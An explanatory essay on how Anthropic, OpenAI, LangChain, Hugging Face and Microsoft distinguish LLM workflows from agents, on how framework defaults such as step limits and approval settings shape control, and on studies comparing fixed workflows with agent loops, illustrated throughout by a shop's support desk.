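Many developers sort systems into two kinds, workflows and agents, instead of ranking them on a ladder. They follow *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, 2024), an Anthropic article that Willison praised for its clear definitions. Workflows follow code paths that a developer wrote beforehand, while an agent's model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's customers were using "agent" for both, so Schluntz and Zhang called both kinds "agentic systems" and kept "agent" for the second. They class routers as workflows, although Ou at one point counts a router as the simplest agent.

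Workflows and agents are both built from what Schluntz and Zhang call the augmented LLM, a language model with search, tools and memory attached. Such a model can write its own search queries and pick tools, and Schluntz and Zhang assume that every call in their patterns has these abilities. Picking a tool therefore isn't enough to make a system an agent. Willison welcomed the term "augmented LLM" because he had seen people call any model with tools an agent, which had never felt right to him.

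### The five workflow patterns

Schluntz and Zhang describe five workflow patterns that they had seen in working products. The patterns leave different decisions to the model.

| Pattern | At the support desk | What the developer decides | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | One call lists the customer's questions, and a second drafts the answers | The number, order and purpose of the calls | The text at each step |
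| Routing | A model labels each email parcel, refund or other, and code starts the matching path | The labels and what happens on each path | The label |
| Parallelization | One call drafts a reply while another checks the email for hidden instructions | How to divide the work and combine the results | The answer to each part |
| Orchestrator-workers | One model splits a long complaint into tasks, other calls handle them, and the answers go into one reply | The stages: plan, carry out, combine | The number and content of the tasks |
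| Evaluator-optimizer | One model drafts a reply, and another returns it with criticism until it meets the shop's rules | The rules and any limit on rounds | Whether the draft needs another round |

Spring AI is a library that connects Java programs to language models, and *Building Effective Agents*, part of its documentation, includes code for the patterns. For a chain, the developer supplies a list of prompts. The program goes through the list once, feeding each answer into the next call, so three prompts always produce three calls. Schluntz and Zhang also let the developer put a "gate", a check in ordinary code, between calls. At the desk, a gate could stop any draft that doesn't mention the order number.

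In Spring AI's router, each label selects a different prompt. Schluntz and Zhang note that older classification software can also choose the label, in which case no language model affects the path.

Parallelization comes in two forms. In sectioning, each call handles a different part of the job, as in the table. In voting, several calls do the same job and code counts the results. For example, three calls could check a refund claim for fraud, and the program could send the claim to an employee if two of them flag it. The developer sets the number of votes required, but the models' answers determine which path the claim takes, much as a router's label does.

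An agent has only the agent loop, with no such arrangement of steps. Schluntz and Zhang add that an agent may pause to ask a person for help, and they recommend agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

Work on the same subject can call for either a workflow or an agent. Schluntz and Zhang use customer service as an example of routing, a type of workflow, but in an appendix they describe customer support as a natural fit for agents because it combines conversation with actions such as refunds.

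### Systems that are hard to classify

Suppose a customer emails a shop about a broken kettle, a double charge and a rude phone call. An orchestrator might divide this email into three tasks and the next email into seven, and nobody at the shop wrote those tasks. Schluntz and Zhang recommend this pattern for work whose subtasks a developer can't predict, yet they class it as a workflow.

Spring AI's outline of the code suggests why "workflow" is a reasonable label for this version of the design. The orchestrator plans the tasks, the workers carry them out, the program combines the answers, and the run ends. The orchestrator can't read the answers and then assign more work. It determines what goes into the second stage, but the developer set the three stages and their order.

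Anthropic has since used nearly the same name for something else. Its account of its Research feature describes a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents in an "orchestrator-worker pattern". Its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists "orchestrator-subagent" among the ways to combine several agents and gives the programming assistant Claude Code as an example. Claude Code's main agent edits files and runs commands itself, and sends out subagents to search a large codebase while it keeps working. The main agent can use what they find to choose its next action, so the work has no fixed stages.

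Anthropic's advice on when to use the orchestrator pattern also changed. In 2024 it recommended the pattern for unpredictable subtasks, and in 2026 for a known sequence of steps, at least over a design in which agents react to each other's messages. If two developers both say they have built an orchestrator, one may have a workflow and the other an agent.

In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, a model decides whether a loop continues, which would make the system a state machine on LangChain's ladder. The decision is narrow when the loop only revises a draft. With a limit of three drafts, the program can stop only after the first, second or third, all paths known to the developer. The decision may also mean little in practice. Anthropic warns that a checking model asked only whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

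But Schluntz and Zhang give a second example, a complex search in which the evaluator decides whether to search again. If the evaluator also chooses the new search terms, the two models together run an agent loop with one tool, because they read results, pick the next action and decide when to stop.

Workflows and agents can also contain each other. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses with nearly the same title as the 2024 article, describes a customer service process that classifies each request and passes it to a simple agent or a team of agents. A developer sets the overall path, and the agents choose their own steps within it.

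The shop could just as easily do the reverse and put the router's whole refund path into a single tool. An agent could then decide whether and when to use the tool, but it couldn't change the refund amount or skip the date check.

A developer can also write the steps in English instead of code. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends first trying a planned sequence as a single agent, with the steps in its prompt. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly suggests turning a company's support scripts into numbered instructions, including what to do when a customer leaves out information. As in a workflow, the developer defines the steps beforehand, but no code enforces them. An agent told to read the refund policy before issuing a refund might still issue the refund first. Schluntz and Zhang define a workflow in terms of code paths, so by their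 definition this system is an agent, however detailed its instructions are.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature to Claude Code that makes the definition even harder to apply. Claude writes a script for the user's task and a separate program runs it, which Claude Code's documentation calls a dynamic workflow. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one script can run tens to hundreds of subagents. The user can read the script and run it again later. The subagents follow a predefined code path, but a model wrote that path, perhaps only minutes earlier. The feature qualifies as a workflow under the 2024 definition, which doesn't specify who has to write the path, but by LangChain's three questions the model has decided a great deal.

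### How OpenAI, LangChain and Willison define an agent

OpenAI's short definition of an agent is a system that independently accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf, which doesn't mention code paths. Its guide adds two more specific requirements. The model has to manage how the task is carried out, which includes recognising when it is complete and handing control back to the user if something fails. The model also has to choose among tools according to the state of the work. OpenAI explicitly excludes simple chatbots, programs that call a model once, and classifiers that label text as positive or negative.

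OpenAI's guide also uses "workflow" differently, to mean the series of steps that achieves a user's goal, such as resolving a complaint, no matter who decides on the steps. An OpenAI agent therefore carries out a workflow, while for Anthropic a system is normally either a workflow or an agent. In OpenAI's support example, a "triage agent" reads a question about a delivery and hands the conversation to an order agent. The handoff is one-way unless the developer adds a route back. Schluntz and Zhang would probably call this step routing, and so part of a workflow.

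Chase (2025) replied to OpenAI's guide within weeks in *How to think about agent frameworks*. He found the guide's short definition too vague to help anyone build an agent and preferred Anthropic's for its precision and umbrella term. But he concluded that in practice both companies mean much the same thing, a model that uses tools in a loop.

Much of the reply concerns OpenAI's criticism that frameworks which make developers draw every branch and loop in advance as a graph are cumbersome for complex, changing tasks. Chase answered that OpenAI had confused how a developer writes a program with how much the model decides. A developer can draw an agent loop as a graph, with one box for the model, one for the tools and arrows in both directions, and the model still chooses a tool on every pass.

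Chase was defending his own company's product, but his point is sound, and it also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's wording. A developer writes the agent loop beforehand, so every agent follows a predefined path if the path is described only as "call the model, run a tool, repeat". The path stops being predefined only when the description includes which tool runs on each pass.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He wanted a definition he could use without explaining it each time, and had already collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and used a model to sort them into 13 groups. Having a goal means the loop eventually ends. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one model can set a goal for another. He also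 doesn't require a separate memory, since the conversation already records the earlier steps.

Willison rejects using "agent" for software that replaces an employee, because software, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for its actions. He also blames OpenAI more than anyone else for the confusion over the word. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, uses it for systems that work independently, its product ChatGPT agent operates a web browser, and the agents in its developer library come close to Willison's own definition.

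Applying the three definitions to the same designs shows where they differ.

| Design | Schluntz and Zhang | OpenAI | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two calls | Workflow | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Router that picks one path | Workflow | Unclear | Not an agent |
| Loop that drafts and checks, without tools | Workflow | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Loop that searches until a model is satisfied | Workflow | Unclear | Probably an agent |
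| Loop over the desk's six tools | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Under OpenAI's definition, it is unclear whether the router is an agent, because its model affects how the task proceeds but doesn't recognise when the task is complete. The model in the search loop does recognise this, but it has only one tool, so it can't choose between tools. The definitions agree on the chain and on the loop over six tools, and disagree only about the designs in between.

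### How the split spread and changed

Other companies quickly took up Anthropic's distinction. Spring AI repeats both definitions and implements all five workflow patterns, but its page leaves more advanced agents for future work. *Workflow Patterns*, from the documentation for the AI SDK developer toolkit, lists five patterns that match Anthropic's under slightly different names. Writing for LangChain in July 2026, Ou adopted the definitions and the umbrella term but treated the difference between workflows and agents as one of degree.

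Some retellings oversimplify the split between workflows and agents. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* lists the workflow patterns and claims that the developer always sets the number of steps and the path before the model sees the input. This is true of a chain, but in the other listed patterns, a router's label determines the path, an orchestrator determines the number of tasks, and an evaluator determines the number of rounds.

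Anthropic's later publications aren't consistent either. Its guide for businesses describes workflows as "predefined and static", then allows models to decide the control flow inside them. It also moves routers and orchestrators out of workflows and into multi-agent systems. By March 2026 Anthropic was presenting sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer as the three main workflow patterns. It compared a workflow to an assembly line, where someone has designed the overall flow but a skilled worker makes the decisions at each station. The workers stand for agents, so a workflow has become a way to organise agents.

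The recommended order of work also changed. Schluntz and Zhang told developers to begin with single model calls and to add multi-step agents only when simpler designs fell short. In 2026 Anthropic advised trying a single agent first and using a workflow only if the agent couldn't do the job reliably. In the guide for businesses, an example online shop starts with one agent for all customer inquiries and later adds a router to separate order queries, product questions and complaints. A developer who followed a ladder from the bottom would build the router first.

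### Whole systems or single decisions?

Whether a whole system counts as a workflow or an agent depends too much on where someone draws its boundary. Suppose one agent answers all of a shop's emails. The shop then adds a router that sends parcel and refund emails down fixed paths and only unusual ones to the agent. The whole system is now a workflow with an agent as one step, but on the unusual emails the model has the same tools and makes the same choices as before.

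Chase reports that nearly all the agentic systems LangChain sees in production combine workflows and agents. He recommends taking Anthropic's workflow diagrams and replacing the model calls with agents, and he considers this combination often the most reliable. LangChain sells software for building such systems, but Anthropic's guides describe the same combinations. If most real systems are mixed, labeling a whole system as one or the other will usually leave out something important.

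The distinction works better when a developer applies it to each decision, asking whether code fixes the decision in advance or a model makes it during the run. For the desk with a router in front and a second model that checks drafts, the answers might look like this.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which of three paths an email takes | A model, once per email |
| How much to pay on the refund path | Code, from the shop's records |
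| What to look up for an unusual email | A model, for up to 20 rounds |
| Whether a draft is good enough | A second model, up to three times |
| Whether the reply leaves the shop | An employee |

The list can include the kinds of choice made in an agent loop, such as which tool to run, with what inputs, and when to stop, but not every individual choice, because nobody knows beforehand how many there will be. For a dynamic workflow, it must also include when each decision is made, because Claude sets the order of the steps before the script starts, as did the model that wrote the whole refund program at once.

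Ou advises deciding step by step, using ordinary code where the requirements are clear and giving the model control where the program has to interpret free text or choose the next action. "Workflow" and "agent" are still useful short descriptions of systems that are almost entirely one or the other. For the desk in the table, either word would fit how it handles some emails but mislead readers about the rest.

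## How have the ladders shaped agent frameworks?

Agent frameworks supply ready-made code for carrying out the decisions that a developer hands to a model. Several companies publish both ladders and frameworks, so a ladder may have shaped a framework's design, or a company may have written the ladder to explain a product it already had.

### The parts each level needs

Developers can easily follow Hugging Face's advice to write chains and routers by hand, because these designs are simple. At the support desk, a router needs a prompt that lists three labels and an "if" statement for each one. A tool call needs more, because the prompt has to explain an exact format for requests, such as a line that starts with "Action:" and continues with the tool's name and input. The program then needs a parser, which is code that finds this line and extracts the name and input. If the model only writes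 that it will now check order 4471, the parser finds no request and the program doesn't run the tool.

A loop adds memory, error logs and retries. Hugging Face argues that these parts have to fit together closely. For example, if a developer changes the request format in the prompt but not in the parser, every tool call fails. The company uses this to argue for a library such as smolagents, which supplies the parts as a set. The last two rows of the table come from the settings Hugging Face lists for smolagents 1.26.0.

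| Level | Parts it adds | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | A prompt and code that handles the answer | The program saves the draft for an employee |
| Router | Labels and a path for each | Parcel, refund, other |
| Tool call | Tool descriptions, a request format and a parser | A line of text becomes a lookup of order 4471 |
| Multi-step agent | Memory, error logs, retries and a step limit | The model still has the delivery date when it reads the refund policy |
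| Multi-agent | A name and description for each agent that the manager can start | A refund agent and a correspondence agent |
| Code agent | Somewhere to run the code and a list of permitted libraries | A new function refunds forty orders |

Developers don't always have to build all of this, because many models now have a built-in way to request tools. The smolagents agent that writes JSON relies on it, but the code agent still uses the older method of extracting code from the model's text.

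Microsoft, which publishes the Agent Framework library for Python and .NET, describes the agent loop in almost the same few lines as Hugging Face. Its list of things to manage is longer and includes permissions, saved state and answers that arrive piece by piece. Microsoft also points out that every action passes through the same few lines of the loop, so a developer can limit the tools, ask for approval or log each step in one place.

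### From ready-made chains to graphs

LangChain started at the lower end of its own ladder. According to Chase, its early software focused on ready-made chains, which helped people get started but were hard to customise and experiment with. The company then spent most of its development effort in the year to July 2024 on two more flexible products, LCEL and LangGraph. LCEL, the LangChain Expression Language, is a notation for joining steps together. In LangGraph, a developer draws the steps as a graph, with boxes for the steps and arrows for the permitted moves between them.

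LangGraph suits the level that Chase calls a state machine. At the support desk, the graph's arrows could let the model alternate between looking up orders and searching past tickets, but lead to the refund tool only through a step that reads the policy. The model would still choose how much to look up, but it could no longer issue a refund before reading the policy, as it could in a plain loop.

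Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, recommended this middle part of the spectrum in its article on Chase because it thought simple chains weren't flexible enough and fully autonomous agents failed too often. The article also explains why the middle is the hardest part to build. A fully autonomous agent can be a short loop that picks an action each time, and a simple router is mostly predictable. In between, the developer has to combine the model's unpredictable choices with a fixed overall flow and track each run's progress.

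The design that Sequoia recommends is therefore also the one for which a framework saves the most work, and the article names LangGraph as software for building it. Sequoia discloses no stake in LangChain in the article. The argument could still be right, but it depended on how weak models were at the time. Sequoia cited a best score of 12–13% on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, and models have improved a great deal since.

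Chase had asked whether better models would make such structures unnecessary. He expected models to take over more of the general reasoning, but not the planning that is specific to one field or company. A good model may look up an order before answering a question about it even if no arrow connects the two steps, but it can't infer that the shop's owner wants to see every refund above £100.

OpenAI, whose developer library is built around a tool loop, criticised such graphs as cumbersome. Chase replied that a graph can contain an agent loop, which also means that LangGraph doesn't limit a developer to one level. A developer can start with a loop, then take decisions away from the model by adding boxes and removing arrows.

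### Separate objects or one loop

Microsoft built the split between workflows and agents into its Agent Framework. The framework replaces two older Microsoft frameworks, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, which went into maintenance mode when Agent Framework 1.0 came out in April 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). In its overview, Microsoft presents agents and workflows as the framework's two main categories of features. It recommends an agent for open-ended tasks and a workflow for well-defined steps whose order the developer wants to control. It advises developers to write an ordinary function instead if one can do the job.

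In its guide to workflows, Microsoft defines a workflow as a predefined sequence of operations, while an agent's steps are dynamic and chosen by the model. A developer builds a workflow from "executors", which do the work, and "edges", which connect them and can carry conditions. For the support desk, one executor would label the email, a second would look up the order in plain code, and an edge would lead to the refund executor only if the label was "refund". An executor can also be an agent, so the shop could send unusual emails to an agent without changing the rest of the graph.

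The two categories match the ladders less closely than these definitions suggest. The first sample program in the overview creates an "agent" without any tools and asks it for the largest city in France. The program makes one model call and prints the answer, so Hugging Face would call it a simple processor. Microsoft also advises using an agent when a single model call is enough, and a workflow when several agents or functions have to work together. Whether Microsoft calls a system a workflow therefore depends partly on how many components it has, as well as on who decides what they do.

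Some of Microsoft's workflows leave many decisions to a model. The framework's ready-made patterns for coordinating several agents reached version 1.0 in July 2026. They range from a fixed sequence to "magentic" orchestration, which Microsoft describes as the least hand-wired. In magentic orchestration, the developer supplies a goal, a manager and a set of specialists, and the manager decides how to use the specialists. A support desk built this way would count as a workflow because of where the pattern sits in the framework, even though a model would choose which agent works on a complaint and when.

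The smolagents library doesn't separate workflows from agents. Both of its agent types, one that writes code and one that writes JSON, are versions of the `MultiStepAgent` class. It has no class for a chain or a router, which fits Hugging Face's advice to write those by hand. A developer who wants fixed steps writes ordinary code around the agent or lowers its step limit.

Spring AI, a Java library, adopted Anthropic's five patterns. A January 2026 copy of its page on the patterns has code only for workflows. That code is in a collection of examples for developers to adapt.

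### What happens if a developer changes nothing

A framework's defaults matter because many developers will keep them. The table gives the published settings that affect control.

| | Microsoft Agent Framework, documentation of March to July 2026 | smolagents 1.26.0, documentation of July 2026 | Spring AI's examples, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows and agents | Separate categories | One loop | Five workflow patterns |
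| Step limit | 40 rounds per request in .NET | 20 steps | A chain ends after its last prompt |
| Approval before a tool runs | Only for tools that the developer marks | No setting listed | No setting shown |
| Saved state | Checkpoints for workflows; message history for agents | A log that the next run can continue | None shown |

Microsoft releases new versions every few weeks or even days, so some of its defaults may have changed. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Microsoft's release notes, lists version 1.28.0 for .NET on 6 November 2026 and 1.26.0 for Python a week later. (The Python version has the same number as the smolagents release by coincidence.)

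Microsoft's limit of 40 rounds and smolagents' limit of 20 steps don't measure the same thing. Microsoft's figure comes from *FunctionInvokingChatClientTests.cs*, a file of automated tests for the .NET component that runs the tools a model requests. A model can request several tools in one round, so 40 rounds can include more than 40 tool calls. Twenty smolagents steps can include far more than 20 calls, because a code agent can call tools repeatedly within one step.

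In March 2026 Microsoft warned that, by default, an agent calls all its tools without the user's approval, and told developers to require approval for high-risk ones. It also recommended checking a tool's inputs, for instance by setting upper and lower limits on numbers. In the support desk's refund tool, such a check could reject any amount above the price of the order, regardless of where the request came from.

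Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains how to add the pause. In Python, the developer sets `approval_mode="always_require"` on the tool. When the model calls the refund tool for the broken kettle, the run ends without a final answer and returns the tool's name and inputs (£35 on order 4471). The program shows these to an employee and passes the yes or no back in a new run. If the developer leaves this step out, the shop doesn't pay the refund, which is safer than paying it without approval. The step limit applies to each request, so the count presumably restarts after every pause.

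In a comment in its sample code, Microsoft goes further and tells developers to use this setting in production. Following that advice literally would require an employee to approve every order lookup, and people who click "yes" all day soon stop reading. The March advice, to require approval only for high-risk tools, suits the support desk better. There it would cover refunds and outgoing emails.

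The smolagents reference page lists no approval setting for either type of agent. Developers can attach functions to each step, but these run at the end of the step, after the refund has gone out. To make the agent get an employee's approval first, a developer would have to write that check into the refund tool.

Approval settings can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. One fix in the November 2026 Python release ensures that a tool keeps its approval policy when a developer uses it through a workflow written as a configuration file. Another separates approvals given to one agent from those of an agent that calls it as a tool. Both fixes suggest that earlier versions could lose or mix up a developer's choices. The .NET release of the same month changed the sample programs so that a refusal includes a reason not to try again, because a model may otherwise keep requesting a call the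 user has just rejected.

Saved state determines what happens after a crash. Microsoft's workflows can save checkpoints and resume from them. For agents, a newer component saves the message history after every model call. If the program crashes after refunding a customer for a kettle but before calling the model again, the saved history may contain the refund request but not the confirmation, and the restarted agent may issue a second refund. The surest protection is a refund tool that blocks a second refund for the same order, and developers have to write that check themselves in any framework.

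### Did the ladders cause these designs?

Spring AI is the clearest case of influence. Its page credits Anthropic, takes its descriptions and diagrams from Anthropic's article, and implements each of the five patterns in code. But the influence is limited to a set of examples, and the library itself connects programs to models regardless of the pattern they follow.

At LangChain, the ladder and the software developed together. Chase showed his levels in talks and posts during 2023, and the work on LCEL and LangGraph was mostly done between the summers of 2023 and 2024. He says the reason for that work was that developers couldn't easily change the ready-made chains. He also presents his account of the levels as a map of his own experience building applications over the previous year. This suggests the ladder described what LangChain's developers were already doing. It may then have helped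 the company decide what to build next, but Chase doesn't claim that it did.

Hugging Face introduced its ladder and the smolagents library in the same announcement. In the documentation, it argues for the library directly after the ladder's table and uses the lower levels as examples of when the library isn't needed. The agent loop is older than both, since Hugging Face took the design from the 2022 ReAct paper.

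Microsoft's definitions appeared after Anthropic's and resemble them, down to the words "predefined" and "dynamic". But businesses used "workflow" for a fixed series of steps long before language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Microsoft credits AutoGen and Semantic Kernel with pioneering the concepts of AI agents and multi-agent coordination. They can't have pioneered the concept of agents in general, because computer scientists have used the term since the 1970s.

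The dates suggest that the ladders mostly described designs that developers had already tried. Once published, the ladders gave people names for those designs, and libraries such as Spring AI could then offer each one as code.

The companies also have commercial reasons to draw ladders the way they do. In his July 2024 post, Chase recommends LangChain for simple chains, LangGraph for more complex systems, and LangSmith, the company's paid platform, to see what an agent did. LangChain therefore offers a product for every level above plain code. Hugging Face gives smolagents away, but users can load agents from the company's site and publish them there. Microsoft's framework works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but its sample programs connect to Microsoft's own cloud service.

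Advice that goes against a company's interest deserves more trust than advice that serves it. Microsoft recommends writing an ordinary function where possible, and a developer who does so may not need its Agent Framework. Hugging Face's advice to write routers by hand goes less against the company's interest, because smolagents has no router. When LangChain and Sequoia recommend the middle levels, a developer should look for evidence from a source that doesn't sell graph-based frameworks.

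### Is the loop now the default?

In 2026 Microsoft still describes the level as the developer's choice. In describing the framework's design, it calls the agent loop the foundation and offers workflows to anyone who needs fixed steps, checkpoints or human review. It has kept developing workflows, and developers can now write them as configuration files, which makes the order of the steps easier to review. This feature has also reached version 1.0.

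The most complete starting point, however, is a loop. On 22 July, Microsoft (2026) released a "harness", a ready-made agent that a developer can create with a single call by supplying a model, instructions and tools. By default, the harness adds the tool loop, planning, notes that last from one user message to the next within a session, approval handling and a way to shorten long conversations. Developers can remove these features, and for simpler jobs they can still use a basic agent with only the tool loop.

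The harness also has the model plan its own steps, whereas in LangGraph the developer defines the steps a run may take. The model writes a to-do list and works through it, while the software stores the list and tracks whether the agent is planning or carrying out the plan. A developer can read the list, just as they can read a graph, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

The harness also changes some control settings. Users can tell it not to ask again about a tool, and it automatically approves some calls that simple rules class as safe. Microsoft's announcement doesn't make clear whether a developer's own tools now wait for consent even if the developer hasn't marked them as needing it. Web search is on by default if the model's provider offers it, so an agent can read untrusted text even if its developer never gave it a search tool.

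More powerful features stay off until the developer turns them on. In July these included running commands on the computer, reading and writing files in a working folder, starting other agents in the background, and restarting the agent until it meets a condition. Restarting adds a second loop around the agent's own, so a limit on rounds per request would not by itself limit how many requests the outer loop starts.

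Hugging Face has gone further in making the loop the default. Its documentation advises developers to lean towards no agentic behaviour, yet the default agent in its smolagents library writes code, which puts it at the top of the company's own ladder. The two positions are compatible if developers install the library only after simpler designs have failed. But developers who begin with the library's defaults start at the top level, and the model's code runs on the same computer as the rest of the program unless they choose a separate environment.

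Developers can therefore still choose a level, but some levels take more work than others. With a harness, the shop could have a working support desk after writing a page of instructions and connecting its six tools. To build a workflow, it would first have to decide what should happen to each kind of email. Sequoia observed in its article that a fully autonomous agent needs very little code, and ready-made harnesses have reduced the amount further.

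## When does giving the model more decisions pay off?

Anthropic, Hugging Face and LangChain all advise developers to use the simplest design that works. Schluntz and Zhang write that agentic systems often give better results but cost more and respond more slowly. Ou warns that using an agent where a workflow would do makes a system needlessly unpredictable, while a workflow used for a job that needs an agent breaks when the input changes. Neither article gives measurements that would help a developer choose between the two.

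Several research groups tested this advice in 2025 and 2026 by running the same model on the same tasks in both designs, and their results don't all agree.

### The same model in a workflow and in a loop

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, made one of the broadest comparisons. Over about six weeks they built fixed workflows for 19 tasks, including questions about financial tables, medical calculations, trip planning and retail customer service. They then gave the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the same tools in an agent loop, and also tried single prompts without tools.

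| Design | Average score (out of 1) | Cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| Agent loop | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single prompt, tuned by hand | 0.56 | $0.46 |
| Single prompt, default wording | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The workflow was cheaper on all 19 tasks and more accurate on 12. Its biggest lead was on the financial tables, where it scored 0.75 to the loop's 0.32. The loop was more accurate on the other seven tasks, but by less than 0.1 on each. Many of the loop's tool calls failed because the model got the format or the content wrong.

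The retail customer service task is the closest to the support desk, and there the loop did slightly better, solving 0.56 of cases against 0.52. The test had only 54 cases, so the difference is about two cases and could be chance. If it is real, the loop would solve four more cases per hundred for an extra $2.28, or 57 cents per additional case solved. That would be worth paying if a failed case only meant passing the email to an employee, but not if wrong refunds cancelled out what the shop saved on employees.

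The comparison favours the workflows in one respect, because the researchers had tuned them by hand for each task while the loop ran on a default prompt. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave the loop tools that a model had derived from records of earlier runs. The loop's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost level with the hand-built workflows at 0.55. But its cost rose to $11.17 per 100 examples, mostly because of one task, compared with $0.49 for the workflows.

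For three tasks, the simplest design that worked contained no language model. Kumar and colleagues had a strong model write workflows, and some of the programs it wrote solved the problems with ordinary search methods. One scored 0.97 on trip planning, compared with 0.21 for the hand-built workflow. This was possible because the test questions had a regular format, which customers' emails usually don't.

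### Fixed order or better instructions?

A fixed workflow takes the choice of the next step away from the model and passes on what the developer knows about the job. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the bank BMO that separated these two effects.

The researchers turned written procedures into graphs. At each point in a graph, the model does one small task using only the rules for that task, and code then picks the next one. They compared this design with a single agent that received the whole policy and managed the procedure itself. They tested five procedures, including retail support, telecom support and payment disputes, using three or four inexpensive models and three runs per case.

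The graph did better in all 18 combinations of procedure and model. On the retail cases, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73.3% of runs with the graph and 55.8% without it. The gap in consistency was larger: the graph solved 65.0% of cases in all three runs, compared with 37.5% for the single agent. Consistency matters to a shop because two customers with the same problem should get the same answer.

Luo and colleagues then kept the graph and changed one feature at a time. In one version the model could choose any task in the graph as the next step. In another, code still chose the next step but the model saw the whole policy each time. The table gives the percentage of cases solved in all three runs.

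| Procedure and model | Original design | Model picks the next step | Whole policy at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |

The column in which the model picks the next step is unusually direct evidence on whether giving the model more decisions helps, because the only change was who made that decision. Performance fell by 12 to 56 percentage points when the model made it. But the model could jump to any step in the graph, including steps the procedure doesn't allow next, so performance might fall much less with a router that has three permitted paths.

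Giving the model too many rules at once did more damage on the disputes than letting it choose the order. A developer may therefore be able to get some of a workflow's advantage by keeping the loop and improving the instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) supports this. Its agent did the same 12 tasks with vague and with detailed instructions, and it passed more checkpoints with the detailed ones at a similar cost.

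Luo and colleagues tested their own system and didn't count the work of writing, checking and updating the graphs. Outsiders can't repeat the two tests that use the bank's private procedures. The program would also enforce any mistake in a graph on every case. Their workflows usually cost more to run than the single agent, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found. A workflow that checks every result and repeats failed tasks can use more model calls than a loop that stops early with a wrong answer.

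### What stronger models change

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested much stronger models than the cheap ones the bank's researchers chose, and on a different kind of job, following directions through simulated buildings. The model decided when to look through a camera, move forward, turn or stop. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the goal in 82.3% of 100 episodes, averaged over three runs. The same model succeeded in 65% and 69% of those episodes when it worked inside two navigation workflows that other researchers had designed.

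The two workflows also differed from the loop in what the model could see and how it moved, so control may not explain the whole gap. A narrower test in the same study restricted movement to points suggested by a separate, trained program. This helped weak models a lot, raising one's success rate from 5% to 43%, but changed the results of the four strongest by two percentage points or less. When Opus 5.5 could choose between the suggested points and its own movements, it succeeded 85.7% of the time, with about 40% fewer model calls and 12% lower cost than with its own movements alone. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did so well with the bank's graphs, succeeded only 38% of the time when it directed its own navigation.

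*OOPMAS* (2026) reports a similar reversal. It compares a fixed workflow, found in advance by an automated search, with workflows that a model designs for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and the per-question workflows scored 51.0%, because the model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, the per-question workflows scored 92.4%, about 27 points ahead. A developer who tested both designs on an older model could therefore choose the wrong one for a newer model.

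A strong model can also make its decisions before the run instead of during it. *ActionEngine* (2026) explores a website beforehand to build a map of its pages, then has a model plan a whole task as a program. It completed 91.2% of web tasks, while Claude Code, working step by step, completed 82.7% with four to six times as many model calls. Without such a map, planning ahead may not help. When Kumar and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write a complete program for each problem before seeing any results, it scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.56 for the loop.

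But the strength of the model doesn't explain every result. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and gave a single agent and a multi-agent workflow the same computing budget. On both tests of questions about long documents, the single agent got more answers right than the workflow, 48.0% to 40.5% on one and 38.0% to 33.0% on the other. A language model had generated the workflow, so one designed by a developer might have done better.

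*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested three models on turning factory scheduling problems into working programs. A direct model call produced a correct formulation and program 14.8% of the time, a single agent 33.3%, and a workflow of several agents 59.3%. All three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did best in the workflow.

The kind of task probably explains part of this. Banks have written procedures and scheduling problems have recognisable stages, so it helps for developers to set the order of work in advance. In an unfamiliar building, the best next move depends on what is behind the next door. Most of the shop's emails are more like the bank's cases than like exploring a building. But none of these experiments tested the strongest current models on company procedures in both a workflow and a loop, so the size of the workflow's advantage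 for those models and tasks is unknown.

### How cost changes the comparison

Agents often get better results partly because developers spend more to run them. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued that comparisons must take cost into account, or developers will build extremely expensive agents just to top a ranking. They proposed plotting each design's accuracy against its cost, so that a developer can discard any design if another is both cheaper and more accurate. This test rules out the loop on Kumar and colleagues' averages, but not on a task such as retail support.

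*Agentless* (Xia and colleagues, 2024) repaired software in three fixed phases: find the faulty code, write a fix, and check the fix. The model never chose the next action. Agentless correctly fixed 96 of the 300 programming problems in SWE-bench Lite for $0.70 per problem, the best result among open-source systems at the time. This showed that a fixed procedure could match elaborate agents in 2024, but the rival systems differed in more than their control flow, and the models were much weaker than today's.

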